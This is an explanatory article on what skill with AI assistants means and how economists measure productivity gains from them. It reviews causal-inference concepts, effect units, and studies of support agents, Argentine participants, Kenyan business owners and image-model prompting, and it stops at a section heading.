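# Skill in using AI assistants and the measurement of productivity gains

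## What skill with an AI assistant means and how its effects are measured

AI assistants are general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that people direct in ordinary language. People use them at work to draft documents, write software, analyse data and answer questions. Economists and computer scientists have spent several years trying to measure how much more people get done with them. This is hard partly because the gain depends on the user as well as the tool. Some people choose suitable tasks for an assistant, explain them well, check the results and change their approach when needed, while others do little of this. The literature has various names for this ability, and "AI fluency" is a common one, but a more neutral term is "interaction skill".

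*Who Uses AI (and How)?*, by the economist Alex Imas, opens with a customer-support agent in Manila and a senior developer in San Francisco who get the same tool. The agent's productivity jumps and the developer barely notices. Even two people at neighbouring desks, with the same job and the same subscription, could get very different gains. "The productivity effect of AI" could then refer to either person's gain, the average of the two, the gain both would make if they used the tool well, or the change in what their employer produces. A study that measures one of these well may contain no information about the others.

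### Five sources of difference

Suppose the two are hospital administrators, and each has to write a report on why patients miss appointments. Their results can come apart for at least five reasons:

- Choosing tasks: one has the assistant sort 3,000 cancellation notes into categories, while the other asks it why this hospital's patients stay away, which it has no means of knowing.
- Specifying them in a prompt, meaning whatever the user types or supplies, files included: one uploads the notes with a list of categories and ten worked examples, and the other types "sort these".
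- Checking and correcting output: one compares fifty of the sorted notes with the originals and finds transport problems filed under illness, while the other pastes the totals straight into the report.
- Organising the work: one has two agents sorting notes and building charts while she drafts the introduction, and the other watches a single chat window until it finishes.
- Domain expertise, or knowledge of the subject itself: one remembers that the clinic changed its booking software in March and suspects that April's spike is an error, while the other writes a page explaining the spike.

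Most accounts of how people work with assistants include choosing, specifying and checking. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) compares the user to a manager who delegates to a team. The manager has to know what she wants, break it into tasks she can explain, judge the team's work and decide whether to delegate at all. The paper argues that this is difficult because it requires metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Someone who has not decided what an email should achieve will struggle to specify it, and someone overconfident in her own judgement will accept a bad draft.

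In *The AI Fluency Framework*, Dakan and Feller (2025) arrived at much the same division for teaching. They call the three abilities delegation, description and discernment, and add a fourth, diligence, for taking responsibility for the result. Neither work measures anyone's skill, so their agreement is better evidence for the vocabulary than for any claim about which ability matters most.

Organising the work is a newer topic, because it mostly arises with agents. A coding agent carries out many steps between messages from the user, such as reading files, editing code and running tests, so one person can run several agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which is based partly on 14 interviews, divides this kind of supervision into planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging parallel sessions. Triaging includes distinguishing an agent's report that it has finished from the developer's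 decision to accept the work.

Agents may also make the older abilities more important. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) distinguishes deciding what to delegate from deciding how, and points out that a long autonomous run leaves the user fewer chances to step in. The opening instructions and the final check then matter more.

### Why the sources are hard to tell apart

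The main problem is that domain expertise works largely through the other four. An expert picks better tasks, writes more exact instructions and notices more errors because she knows the subject.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied a task where this happens. They gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and a coding agent (GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6) to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data set does not record who left, so someone has to invent a stand-in for that information. In the researchers' pilot, an agent given the whole brief in one prompt built the stand-in from the same columns it then used for prediction. A model built this way mostly recovers a rule the agent itself wrote, so its accuracy of around 90 per cent or more does not show whether it can predict who will leave.

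Catching this takes both interaction skill, because the participant has to check the output, and data science knowledge, because she has to know what a prediction target is. A researcher could reasonably score it as either.

Ma and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors by following the main task with two exercises, in which participants improved a plan and evaluated a notebook of finished analysis. Everyone started from the same material and worked without AI, so the results reflect their own ability to steer and evaluate. The exercises separate judging work from generating it, but not from knowing the subject.

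How much the user matters also varies with the task. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a mathematical model of how people learn when they can delegate, represents this with a single weight, *w*. In the baseline case, meant to describe tasks like routine homework problems and isolated bugs, the quality of delegated work depends only on the AI. As *w* rises, quality depends more on the user's ability to prompt, steer and revise, as in writing a paper. At *w* = 1, the assisted work is exactly as good as what the user would have produced alone. The weight is a modeling assumption, and the paper does not measure it for real jobs. If the assumption is roughly right, two researchers could test equally skilled people and disagree about whether skill matters because one of them set routine problems.

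Study designs also make skill hard to measure. Ma and colleagues point out that collections of recorded sessions usually show what a person did with an agent but not how much the person knew beforehand, while controlled experiments can account for such differences but often use short, bounded tasks. Researchers therefore use years in a profession as a proxy for domain expertise and months of using the tool as a proxy for interaction skill, although those who have used the tool longest may also be the best educated or the most enthusiastic.

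### From output per hour to the effect of AI

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines labour productivity as the quantity of goods and services people produce divided by the hours they work. An administrator who finishes 12 reports in 40 hours produces 0.3 an hour. If she finishes them in 32 hours with an AI assistant, she produces 0.375. Her time has fallen by 20 per cent and her productivity has risen by 25 per cent, so figures for time saved and extra output cannot be compared without conversion. The ratio also counts every report equally, whatever its value, which is why METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asks separately about the speed and value of work.

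The Bureau lists several reasons output per hour can rise, including better technology, more skilled workers, better management, economies of scale, and more equipment or purchased services. A rise in the year an office buys AI subscriptions therefore does not, by itself, show that AI caused it.

For one person, the effect is the outcome with AI minus the outcome without it, on the same task under the same conditions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, write this as $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, where $i$ is the person, 1 means with AI and 0 means without. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so the effect cannot be observed directly. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If the administrator writes her report with the assistant, nobody will see the report she would have written without it. Having her write it again unaided does not solve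 the problem, because she now knows what is in it. If she writes a different report instead, the differences between the reports could also affect the outcome.

The average effect, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, is easier to estimate. The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, so researchers can compare the average outcome of a group with AI to that of a comparable group without it, and no one has to be in both groups. But the average doesn't show how the effect varies among workers. The table gives the extra reports per month that each of five workers would finish with an assistant, in three invented offices.

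| Worker | Equal gains | One large gain | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +10 | +8 |
| B | +2 | 0 | +6 |
| C | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| D | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| E | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| Average | +2 | +2 | +2 |

In the office with one large gain, nobody's gain matches the average. Economists call such uneven effects heterogeneity. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) presents sets of graphs with the same average effect but very different individual effects. In one graph, a treatment does nothing below a threshold, like a training course that requires some minimum preparation. In another, only people in the middle of the range benefit. Both patterns could occur with AI assistants, since a user may need some knowledge of the subject to use the help, and a leading expert may have little left to gain.

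They also discuss a hypothetical drug that raises survival from 30 to 55 per cent. Out of 1,000 patients, the drug might save 250, while 300 would live and 450 would die either way. But a drug that saved 350 and killed 100 would have the same average effect.

An average therefore, in their words, "depends on who is being averaged over". If a tool helps novices write four more reports a month and veterans write no more than before, the average gain is two reports in a team of half novices and 0.4 in a team with one novice in ten. Two studies of the same tool could report those figures and both be right. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that headline averages will systematically misrepresent the benefit to any specific user or team. This is a fair warning against using an average to predict one person's gain, but an employer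 with a thousand staff may well want to know the average.

The phrase "the effect of AI" has a more basic problem. Wang and colleagues explain that the standard framework assumes a treatment has only one version. A fixed dose of a drug comes close to meeting this assumption, but access to an assistant does not. One person pastes in the question and copies out the answer, while another spends an hour supplying context and challenging the drafts, yet both count as treated. A study of access therefore estimates the effect of access as those participants used it, with whatever training they had, on the tasks they were given.

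The framework also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes. This assumption fails in an office when someone with the tool passes finished work to a colleague in the comparison group.

### Trials, logs and surveys

A randomised trial assigns the AI to people or tasks by chance. Motivation and talent don't affect the assignment, so the two groups are alike on average, and a difference in their results beyond what luck would produce is an effect of the AI. This is the best way to establish an average effect, overall or for groups such as novices. But a trial cannot reveal each person's gain, and one that compares only the two means would produce the same result in all three offices above. Comparing gains between groups also takes a much larger sample, which Gelman and colleagues put at 16 times that needed for the main effect, under some reasonable assumptions.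 A small trial is therefore less reliable on who gained most than on the average gain.

Trials also tend to remove some of the sources of difference. Experimenters often pick the task and show people how to use the tool, so Imas regards their results as closer to AI's potential productivity than to what people achieve on their own. METR (2026) notes, in an analysis of its staff's coding sessions, that a trial in which developers finish one task at a time may miss gains from running agents in parallel. Random assignment also covers only those who agree to take part, a selection effect that METR (2026) encountered in its trials with software developers.

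Usage logs record what people typed and what the assistant did. They show how people ordinarily use the tool, across far more tasks than any experiment covers, but not what would have happened without it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that software engineers would build less or build differently without these tools, so the time needed to reproduce their output by hand overstates the productivity gain.

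Much of the skill is missing from chat logs too. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, based *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) on Dakan and Feller's framework of 24 behaviours, but could observe only 11 of them in conversations. A user who checks a contract line by line on paper looks the same in the transcript as a user who never reads it. The time spent checking is also missing, which is one reason Anthropic thinks its estimates of time savings from chat logs may be too high.

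Surveys can cover what the other two methods miss, including work done without AI, people who avoid it, and their reasons. They cannot establish how much anyone gains, because respondents have to estimate how last month would have gone without the assistant. Those estimates can be badly wrong, as METR saw in its trials with software developers. This is a particular problem when studying uneven effects, because if confident users overrate their gains more than cautious ones do, a survey will report differences in optimism as large differences in benefit.

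### Per cent, percentage points and standard deviations

Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, lists studies that report results in per cent, percentage points and standard deviations. Eurostat, in *Percentage change* (2021), calculates a change in per cent by dividing the later number by the earlier one, subtracting 1 and multiplying by 100. A change in percentage points is the difference between two rates. If the share of correctly sorted notes goes from 40 to 50 per cent, it has risen by 10 percentage points, or by 25 per cent.

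Standard deviations are useful when the outcome has no natural unit, such as a grader's marks for an essay. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. If marks without AI average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a gain of 5 marks is half a standard deviation. If the marks follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average writer above about 69 per cent of the comparison group. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 5, the same 5 marks would be a full standard deviation, so effects in this unit are only loosely comparable between studies.

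The meaning of an effect size also depends on which quantity is measured. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a paper on software maintenance, reports some effects in standard deviations of a productivity level inferred from developers' own ratings, which is quite different from output per hour.

The choice of unit can change who seems to benefit more from an assistant. If a novice goes from resolving two cases an hour to three, and a veteran goes from six to eight, the novice has the larger percentage gain (50 per cent against 33 per cent), but the veteran gains twice as many cases an hour.

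## Support agents, online problem-solvers and Kenyan entrepreneurs: who gains when AI is handed out

In each of the three main studies below, a company or an experimenter gave many people the same AI assistant. The weaker performers gained most in two of the studies, but in the third they seem to have ended up worse off than they would have been without it. The studies differ in how much they left to the user, which may explain the different results, though they differ in several other ways too.

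| Participants | AI model | What the user decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,172 support agents, 2020–21 | GPT-3, trained further on support chats | Whether to use each suggested reply | Customer issues resolved per hour |
| 1,174 adults in Argentina, 2025 | GPT-4.1, preloaded with the task's report | What to ask for and what to submit | Marks for one written answer |
| 640 business owners in Kenya, 2023 | GPT-4, set up as a business adviser | What to ask about and which advice to act on | Revenue and profit |

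### Support agents with suggested replies

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a Fortune 500 software company whose agents answer small American businesses' technical questions by chat. Most of the agents work in the Philippines, like the one in Imas's example. The average chat lasts about 40 minutes, and agents spend most of that time finding out what is wrong.

The assistant processed each chat in real time and showed the agent suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. The agent could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Agents didn't have to write prompts or decide when to consult the tool, so the only skill they needed to use it was checking its output. The tool's developer had trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on past support chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by top performers.

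Managers decided which agents got the tool and when, so access was not randomised. Places were limited because agents first had to attend a three-hour online training session, which only two people ran, and because the company had capped the number of agents it would pay for. Managers tended to send members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. The average share of a team's active agents with the tool rose from 5 per cent in October 2020 to 70 per cent by January 2021.

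This staggered rollout let the researchers compare agents who already had the tool with agents who did not yet have it. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the agents managers chose were already more productive. They resolved 2.0 chats an hour before they got the tool, against 1.7 for agents who never got it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents who get the tool go from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved chats an hour, while agents without it go from 1.7 to 1.9 over the same months. The first group improved by 0.5 and the second by 0.2, so the method credits the tool with the remaining 0.3. The regression behind the real estimate is:

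$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of issues that agent $i$ resolves per hour in month $t$. The term $\delta_t$ covers anything that affects everyone that month, such as tax season, $\alpha_i$ covers the agent's usual level, and $X_{it}$ covers months of experience. $AI_{it}$ equals 1 once the agent has the tool, $\beta$ is the effect of access, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. Including the terms for individual agents and their experience lowers the estimate of $\beta$ from 0.47 issues an hour, or 24 per cent of the starting average, to 0.30, or 15 per cent. More than a third of the apparent gain therefore came from differences in who had the tool and how experienced they were.

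The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which would be false if managers picked agents who were about to improve. The researchers tried to remove the managers' choices from the estimate by replacing each agent's start date with the first date on which anyone in the same team got access. This gave a gain of 0.55 chats an hour, larger than the main estimate, so the selection of improving agents probably didn't create the effect. The company had also run a pilot with about 50 agents, giving the tool to half of them at random. The results were similar, but the researchers had no records of the pilot's control group, so they compared its AI users with all the other agents who lacked the tool.

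A trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, is better evidence on this point. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that Alibaba randomly assigned its chat agents either to use an assistant that suggested text or to a control group. Agents with the assistant finished chats faster and got higher customer ratings. Lower-performing agents improved their ratings most and accounted for most of the reduction in chat time.

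#### Who gained

Most of the 15 per cent gain at the software company came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents, who can handle several at once, took on more of them. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction barely changed.

The researchers also ranked agents on their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the tool. The lowest fifth went on to resolve 36 per cent more issues an hour. The top fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Experience shows much the same pattern: agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolved chats an hour, while those with over a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 chats an hour within two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. (In their 2023 working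 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 14 per cent and the novices' at 34 per cent, and people still quote these older figures.)

The likely reason is that the tool spread the habits of the best agents. Its suggestions showed novices solutions they did not know, but mostly repeated what top performers already did. Consistent with this, the tool shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14 per cent, but chats about the most common ones by only about 10 per cent. Agents already know the common problems well, and the tool offers no suggestions where it has too little training data.

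#### How closely agents followed the suggestions

On average, agents followed 38 per cent of the suggestions they saw, either by sending the text or by typing something very similar. Productivity rose by about 10 per cent even among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and by close to 25 per cent among the fifth who followed the most.

This does not prove that following suggestions raises output, since the tool may have best suited the agents who followed it most. Many of the sceptical agents later changed their minds. The third of agents with the lowest rates followed fewer than 20 per cent of suggestions at first, but increased that rate by more than half by the fifth month.

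Agents at all skill levels followed suggestions at similar rates, so heavier use of the tool can't explain the weaker agents' larger gains. Each suggestion probably helped them more.

The top agents increased their use of the tool as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their chats slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some accepted an adequate suggestion rather than take the time to write a better reply. Following the tool helped most agents, but even in this narrow job it was useful to know when to ignore it.

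During software outages, when no suggestions appeared, agents who had used the tool for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it. Only those who had followed suggestions closely from the beginning did so. Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy, but they suggest that agents learned from the suggestions they followed.

### One business problem for everyone

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in Argentina that compared people with two levels of education. The researchers recruited 1,174 people aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished secondary school but had either not started a further degree or completed less than half of one. The more educated group had completed more than half. Firms tend to hire people with similar schooling for the same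 job, so the researchers worked outside firms to get a wider range of education levels.

Each participant received an email from a fictional boss at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, with a report containing text, a figure and a table. They had to answer three questions about what had gone wrong and propose a solution. The best answers earned gift cards worth about 18 US dollars. A randomly chosen group also got a chat window with an assistant based on GPT-4.1, and 84 per cent of that group used it.

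These users could ask for anything, but the researchers had removed some of the difficulty. They had already loaded the report into the assistant, so nobody could get a poor answer by forgetting to supply it, as someone might at work. Users also started with a short tutorial on giving the assistant instructions and context.

An AI model, GPT-5-mini, marked each answer ten times against a detailed scheme, with two thirds of the marks for content and one third for writing. Two economics students also marked a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI, and the correlation between their marks and the model's was above 0.9.

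Without AI, the higher-education group scored 0.548 standard deviations above the lower-education group. All standard deviations are of the lower group's marks without AI. The assistant raised the lower group's marks by 1.242 standard deviations and the higher group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its former size. The remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

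The lower group with AI also did much better than the higher group without it. With AI, the share who found the root cause of the problem rose from 50 to 84 per cent in the lower group and from 65 to 88 per cent in the higher group.

#### What the chat logs show

Both groups used the assistant about equally, sending an average of nearly three messages and asking for help with about 61 per cent of the parts of the task. The share of the task that users asked for help with predicted their scores better than the other habits the researchers examined. It alone accounts for 42 per cent of the variation in scores among users, and all the measures together account for 49 per cent. The two groups hardly differed in this habit, which helps to explain why the gap between them narrowed so much.

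The two education groups differed more in how they asked. The higher-education users gave more detailed instructions on how to reason about the problem, by 0.17 standard deviations on the researchers' index, and were more likely to spread their requests over several deliberate steps (22 per cent against 14). More of them also opened with a highly specific message (36 per cent against 29), though that difference could be due to chance. The lower-education users more often pasted the assistant's text straight into their answer (70 per cent against 60).

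Cruces and colleagues think these habits help explain why some of the gap remained. Their figures support this better for the instructions than for the pasting. Users who pasted the assistant's whole answer scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher than those who pasted parts of it, and about 0.75 higher than those who paraphrased it. The more educated group's remaining advantage therefore probably didn't come from rewriting the assistant's text.

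Better instructions could matter more. If we multiply the difference between the groups on each habit by the difference in scores associated with that habit, the higher group's advantage in instructions, opening messages and workflow would account for about 0.1 standard deviations in total, which is most of the remaining gap. This is an upper estimate, because the habits overlap and people who write good instructions may also be better at the task.

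#### What remained without the assistant

Right after the task, everyone answered questions about the same case without AI. Lower-education participants who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not. The corresponding gain of 0.071 for higher-education participants could be due to chance. Among participants who had used the assistant, a gap of 0.2 remained between the two education groups, larger than when they had the assistant.

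The gain came entirely from an open question about the root cause; scores on the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Many participants had just read the correct diagnosis on their screens, so the gain shows that they had taken it in, not that they could solve a new problem. The researchers therefore call it "carry over" rather than "learning".

They also divided the people with access by how much help they requested and how long they spent on the task. Among those who requested a lot of help, the quick and the slow did about equally well on the task, at 1.97 and 1.88 standard deviations, so a manager who saw only the submitted emails could not have told them apart. Without the assistant, the quick group scored 0.07 and the slow group 0.73.

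Time is a rough measure of effort, and people who work slowly may be more conscientious. But the difference remains after adjusting for education, age and work experience.

### An adviser for Kenyan business owners

Business owners choose what to work on, so an AI assistant for them has no set task. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Random assignment gave 322 owners an AI adviser they could message on WhatsApp and the other 318 a standard business guide.

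The guide served as a placebo, so that both groups were offered some help. Hardly anyone seems to have used it, and only one owner in the study mentioned it when describing changes to the business.

The adviser was GPT-4 with standing instructions about Kenyan small businesses. For example, it suggested raising money through family or an informal savings group instead of venture capital. It usually gave three to five pieces of advice, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one. Owners asked about crop pests, customers who did not pay and missing goods. They had to decide which advice to follow and carry it out themselves, whereas the participants in Argentina could paste in an answer.

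The owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit in four surveys over the next two months, and the researchers combined these figures into one index. On average, the adviser raised the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. This is consistent with no effect or a modest one in either direction.

The researchers had planned to look separately at businesses whose performance before the experiment was above or below the median. The weaker businesses did 0.09 standard deviations worse with the adviser (interval −0.15 to −0.03), or about 8 per cent. The stronger ones did 0.19 standard deviations better (interval −0.02 to 0.38), or about 15 per cent, but this gain is less well established than the loss because its interval includes zero.

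The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 per cent and reports that the stronger owners "may have benefited by over 15%". Otis and colleagues correct for the number of tests in the online appendix, and the difference between the groups still holds.

Familiarity with chatbots does not seem to explain the split. According to the appendix, 36 per cent of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the adviser's effect on them was not clearly different from its effect on the rest. (In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers later wrote that 80 per cent had never used a generative AI tool, which is incompatible with the appendix.)

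#### Two explanations from the same logs

In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that the weaker owners did worse because they had sought help with harder tasks. The researchers dropped this explanation in a revised version, and in the published paper they attribute the difference to the advice that owners chose to implement.

According to the newer account, the two groups asked for similar help. The weaker owners sent a median of 9 messages and the stronger ones 8.5, on similar topics. Otis and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict an owner's group from her messages. It was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than always guessing the larger group. It also failed to distinguish the groups when given the adviser's answers. These tests are fairly coarse and could have missed modest differences. The interval for the first result runs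 from 42 to 58 per cent.

The difference was clearer in what the owners then did. When asked about recent changes to their businesses, 39 per cent of the weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was 11.8 percentage points higher among those with it. A price cut lowers both revenue and profit if it doesn't bring in enough extra customers.

The stronger owners described more specific changes. One rented out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found other sources of power for blackouts. The stronger owners as a group used 20 per cent more rare words than similar owners without the adviser, which the researchers took as a sign of changes tailored to the business. They were also much more likely than the weaker owners to mention the adviser without being asked.

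This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the split itself. It rests on exploratory counts of words in the owners' descriptions, and nobody checked whether the discounts caused the losses. The change between drafts is a reason for extra caution, because the same researchers drew two different accounts from the same logs. Both accounts depend on the user's choices, as the weaker owners chose the wrong tasks for the assistant in the first and misjudged its output in the second.

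### Whether a set task narrows the gap

Otis and colleagues argue that their result differs from earlier ones because they left more to the user. Most earlier experiments used a well-defined task on which the AI's suggestions were either mostly good or mostly bad, so everyone who used the tool got a similar benefit or a similar harm. When people ask for help running a business, the AI gives a mixture of good and bad suggestions. The appendix illustrates this with a bell-shaped spread of advice, with price discounts on the harmful side and rented gaming accessories on the helpful side. Two owners who receive the same advice can get very different results, depending on which suggestions they follow.

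Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that experiments have to give people the same task to compare them fairly, but people in real jobs rarely have the same tasks. For example, a first-year associate at a law firm drafts memos, while a partner manages clients and sets legal strategy. If both had to write the same memo with AI, the associate might well gain more, but the firm couldn't learn from that how AI changes the gap between them in their normal work.

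A simple version of the idea is that AI narrows gaps when someone else sets the task and widens them when users choose their own. The three studies fit this pattern, as does some non-experimental evidence. Cruces and colleagues cite work by Daniotti and colleagues (2026) on more than 160,000 software developers, in which productivity gains were concentrated among experienced developers.

But the choice of task probably doesn't separate stronger owners from weaker ones. If the Kenyan researchers' latest account is right, both groups raised similar problems, and the difference came when they had to sort the answers.

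A better version may be that AI narrows gaps when people can do well by using its output largely unchanged, and widens them when people have to tell good output from bad. Each study has some evidence for this. Support agents who followed more suggestions gained more. In Argentina, participants who pasted in the whole answer scored at least as well as those who reworked it. In Kenya, the weaker business owners seem to have acted on the most generic advice and lost money. The two versions usually lead to the same prediction because experimenters tend to set tasks with a clear right answer.

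The two versions predict different results in a few cases. In a university debating competition studied by Roldan (2024), the more able debaters gained more from AI, according to Cruces and colleagues. This fits the second version, because debaters have to choose arguments and defend them against an opponent. The simple version predicts a narrower gap, because the topic is set. The best support agents are another case. Their task was fixed, but some of the AI's suggestions were worse than what they would have written, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

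A reader's comment under Lichtinger's essay suggests why the two versions overlap. A model is more likely to be right on a well-defined problem, and a user can more easily tell whether it is. Both are harder when the problem is vague, so the user's own judgement matters more.

None of the three studies tests either version directly. To do that, researchers would have to give similar people the same assistant and randomly assign each person either a set task or a choice of tasks. They could also vary how much of the assistant's advice is bad. Without such a trial, we are comparing three groups of people in different countries and occupations, and anything else that differs between them could explain the results.

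### Rival explanations

If a scale has a maximum, people near the top have less room to improve, so the gap between groups can narrow even if the AI helps both equally. This ceiling effect may have occurred to some extent in Argentina. With the assistant, about 21 per cent of the higher-education group scored 9.75 or more out of 10, against 13 per cent of the lower-education group, so the scale could have hidden part of the higher group's lead. Cruces and colleagues reply that the ceiling is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing, because most scores were still well spread out.

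The number of issues a support agent can resolve in an hour has no fixed maximum, but the tool in effect limited how much the best agents could gain, because its suggestions came partly from their chats and so had little to add to their work. Profits have no such limit, and a stronger owner could benefit from advice that no competitor had used. Ceilings could explain some of the contrast between the studies, but not why the weaker owners in Kenya lost money.

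Model age alone does not explain the results, since gaps narrowed with GPT-3 and GPT-4.1 but widened with GPT-4, which came between them. All three models are now old, however, and this could especially affect the Kenyan result. The AI adviser had no information about a business except what its owner typed. A newer assistant that examined the accounts, or asked about competitors before recommending a price cut, might give the weaker owners fewer bad suggestions to sort through. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the Kenya study's researchers call this kind of added context promising but still an open challenge.

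Better models could also change the result on set tasks. Cruces and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 was good at organising information and writing fluently, which the less educated participants most needed help with. As models improve at other things, more educated people could gain as much as the less educated, or more.

An email's mark depends only on the email, while a business's profit also depends on customers, competitors and how much the owner can invest. Before the experiment, monthly profits ranged from 2,650 Kenyan shillings near the bottom of the sample to over 55,000 near the top. An owner near the top can buy a new detergent or gaming equipment and wait for it to pay off. An owner near the bottom may know that a price cut is a poor idea but be unable to afford anything else. In that case, the AI adviser would have widened the profit gap because some owners had more money to invest,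 even if their judgement was the same.

The studies also differ in how quickly people could see whether the AI's advice worked. A support agent could see a customer react within minutes and try something else in the next chat. A shop owner who lowered her prices might need weeks to see the effect on her profits, and by then other things would have changed too.

The size of the split also depends partly on the unit of measurement, which determines how much a gain for a small business counts relative to a gain for a large one. Otis and colleagues measured revenue and profit in shillings, which gives large businesses more influence on the result. Their results were weakest when they used a transformation similar to a logarithm, which is closer to measuring percentage changes. They consider this transformation inappropriate because it exaggerates differences between businesses that earn almost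 nothing, which is a reasonable objection.

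## Image matching and medical self-diagnosis: how much depends on what users type

In the Argentine experiment, the researchers had already loaded the report into the assistant, so participants could not leave out anything important. People usually have to describe the problem themselves, and the assistant has only their description to work from. Two experiments measured how much that description matters. In one, people tried to copy a picture; in the other, they tried to diagnose an imaginary patient. Other researchers have varied the wording of prompts without human participants, to see whether "please" or "think step by step" improves the answers.

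### Replaying prompts on a different image model

When people get better results from a newer model, part of the improvement may come from how they write their prompts for it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, separated this part from the improvement due to the model itself. In December 2023 they showed each of 1,893 online participants a target picture, such as an architectural photograph, and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible with an image model. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model, or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. Everyone made at least ten attempts within 25 minutes, and the best-performing fifth earned triple pay. The models kept no memory of earlier attempts, so every prompt had to contain the whole description.

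The researchers scored the copies using CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers. They calculated how closely each copy's list matched the target's, with an exact match scoring 1. The same prompt produces a different image each time, so they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores.

Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL-E 2, a fairly small gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer, and they were more likely to refine their last prompt than to start afresh. To find out how much the prompts contributed, the researchers reran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the average scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

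| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Along the top row, only the model changes, which adds 0.0084. Down the right-hand column, only the prompts change, which adds another 0.0079 (the figures do not quite sum because of rounding). By this calculation, the model accounts for 51 per cent of the gain and the users' new prompts for 48 per cent.

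However, the split depends on which change is counted first. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020, which could be due to chance, and the better model then adds 0.0144, so the prompts' share falls to 12 per cent. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 0.0060 of the gain, more than a third, appears only when both the prompts and the model change, as the extra detail did little to improve DALL-E 2's results. The researchers' order suits an employer who has already bought the new model and wants to know how much staff would lose by reusing their old prompts. Even then, "about half" is rough, because the estimate for the prompts is imprecise (p = 0.024).

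The experiment is also better evidence about average users than about the gap between good and bad ones. Participants adapted to the model by trial and error in a single session, without training. Those with weaker results gained more from the upgrade overall, but the part of the gain that came from new prompts did not clearly vary with performance.

#### Whether better models make skill matter less

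Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why an upgrade might help weaker users more. The quality of the result is

$$Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's capability, $s$ is the user's skill and $x$ is the effort she puts into her prompts. Each unit of effort costs $k$, and she chooses the effort that maximises $Q - kx$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta s e^{-\theta s x} = k$, so she ends up with quality $Q^* = 1 - k/(\theta s)$.

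Suppose that $k$ is 0.05 and the old model's capability is 0.4. A user with skill 0.5 reaches a quality of 0.75, and one with skill 1 reaches 0.875. If capability doubles to 0.8, they reach 0.875 and about 0.94. Skill still helps, but the gap between the two users halves because there is less left to improve.

The paper also says that people put more effort into their prompts when the model improves. In its equations, this holds only when $\theta s$ is less than about 2.7 times $k$, that is, when effort is burdensome. In the example above, the less skilled user would cut her effort from 6.9 units to 5.2, because the better model gets her close to the maximum with less work. The longer prompts in the experiment are therefore a finding about those participants, and the theory does not imply that they would follow every upgrade.

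### What automatic rewriting did

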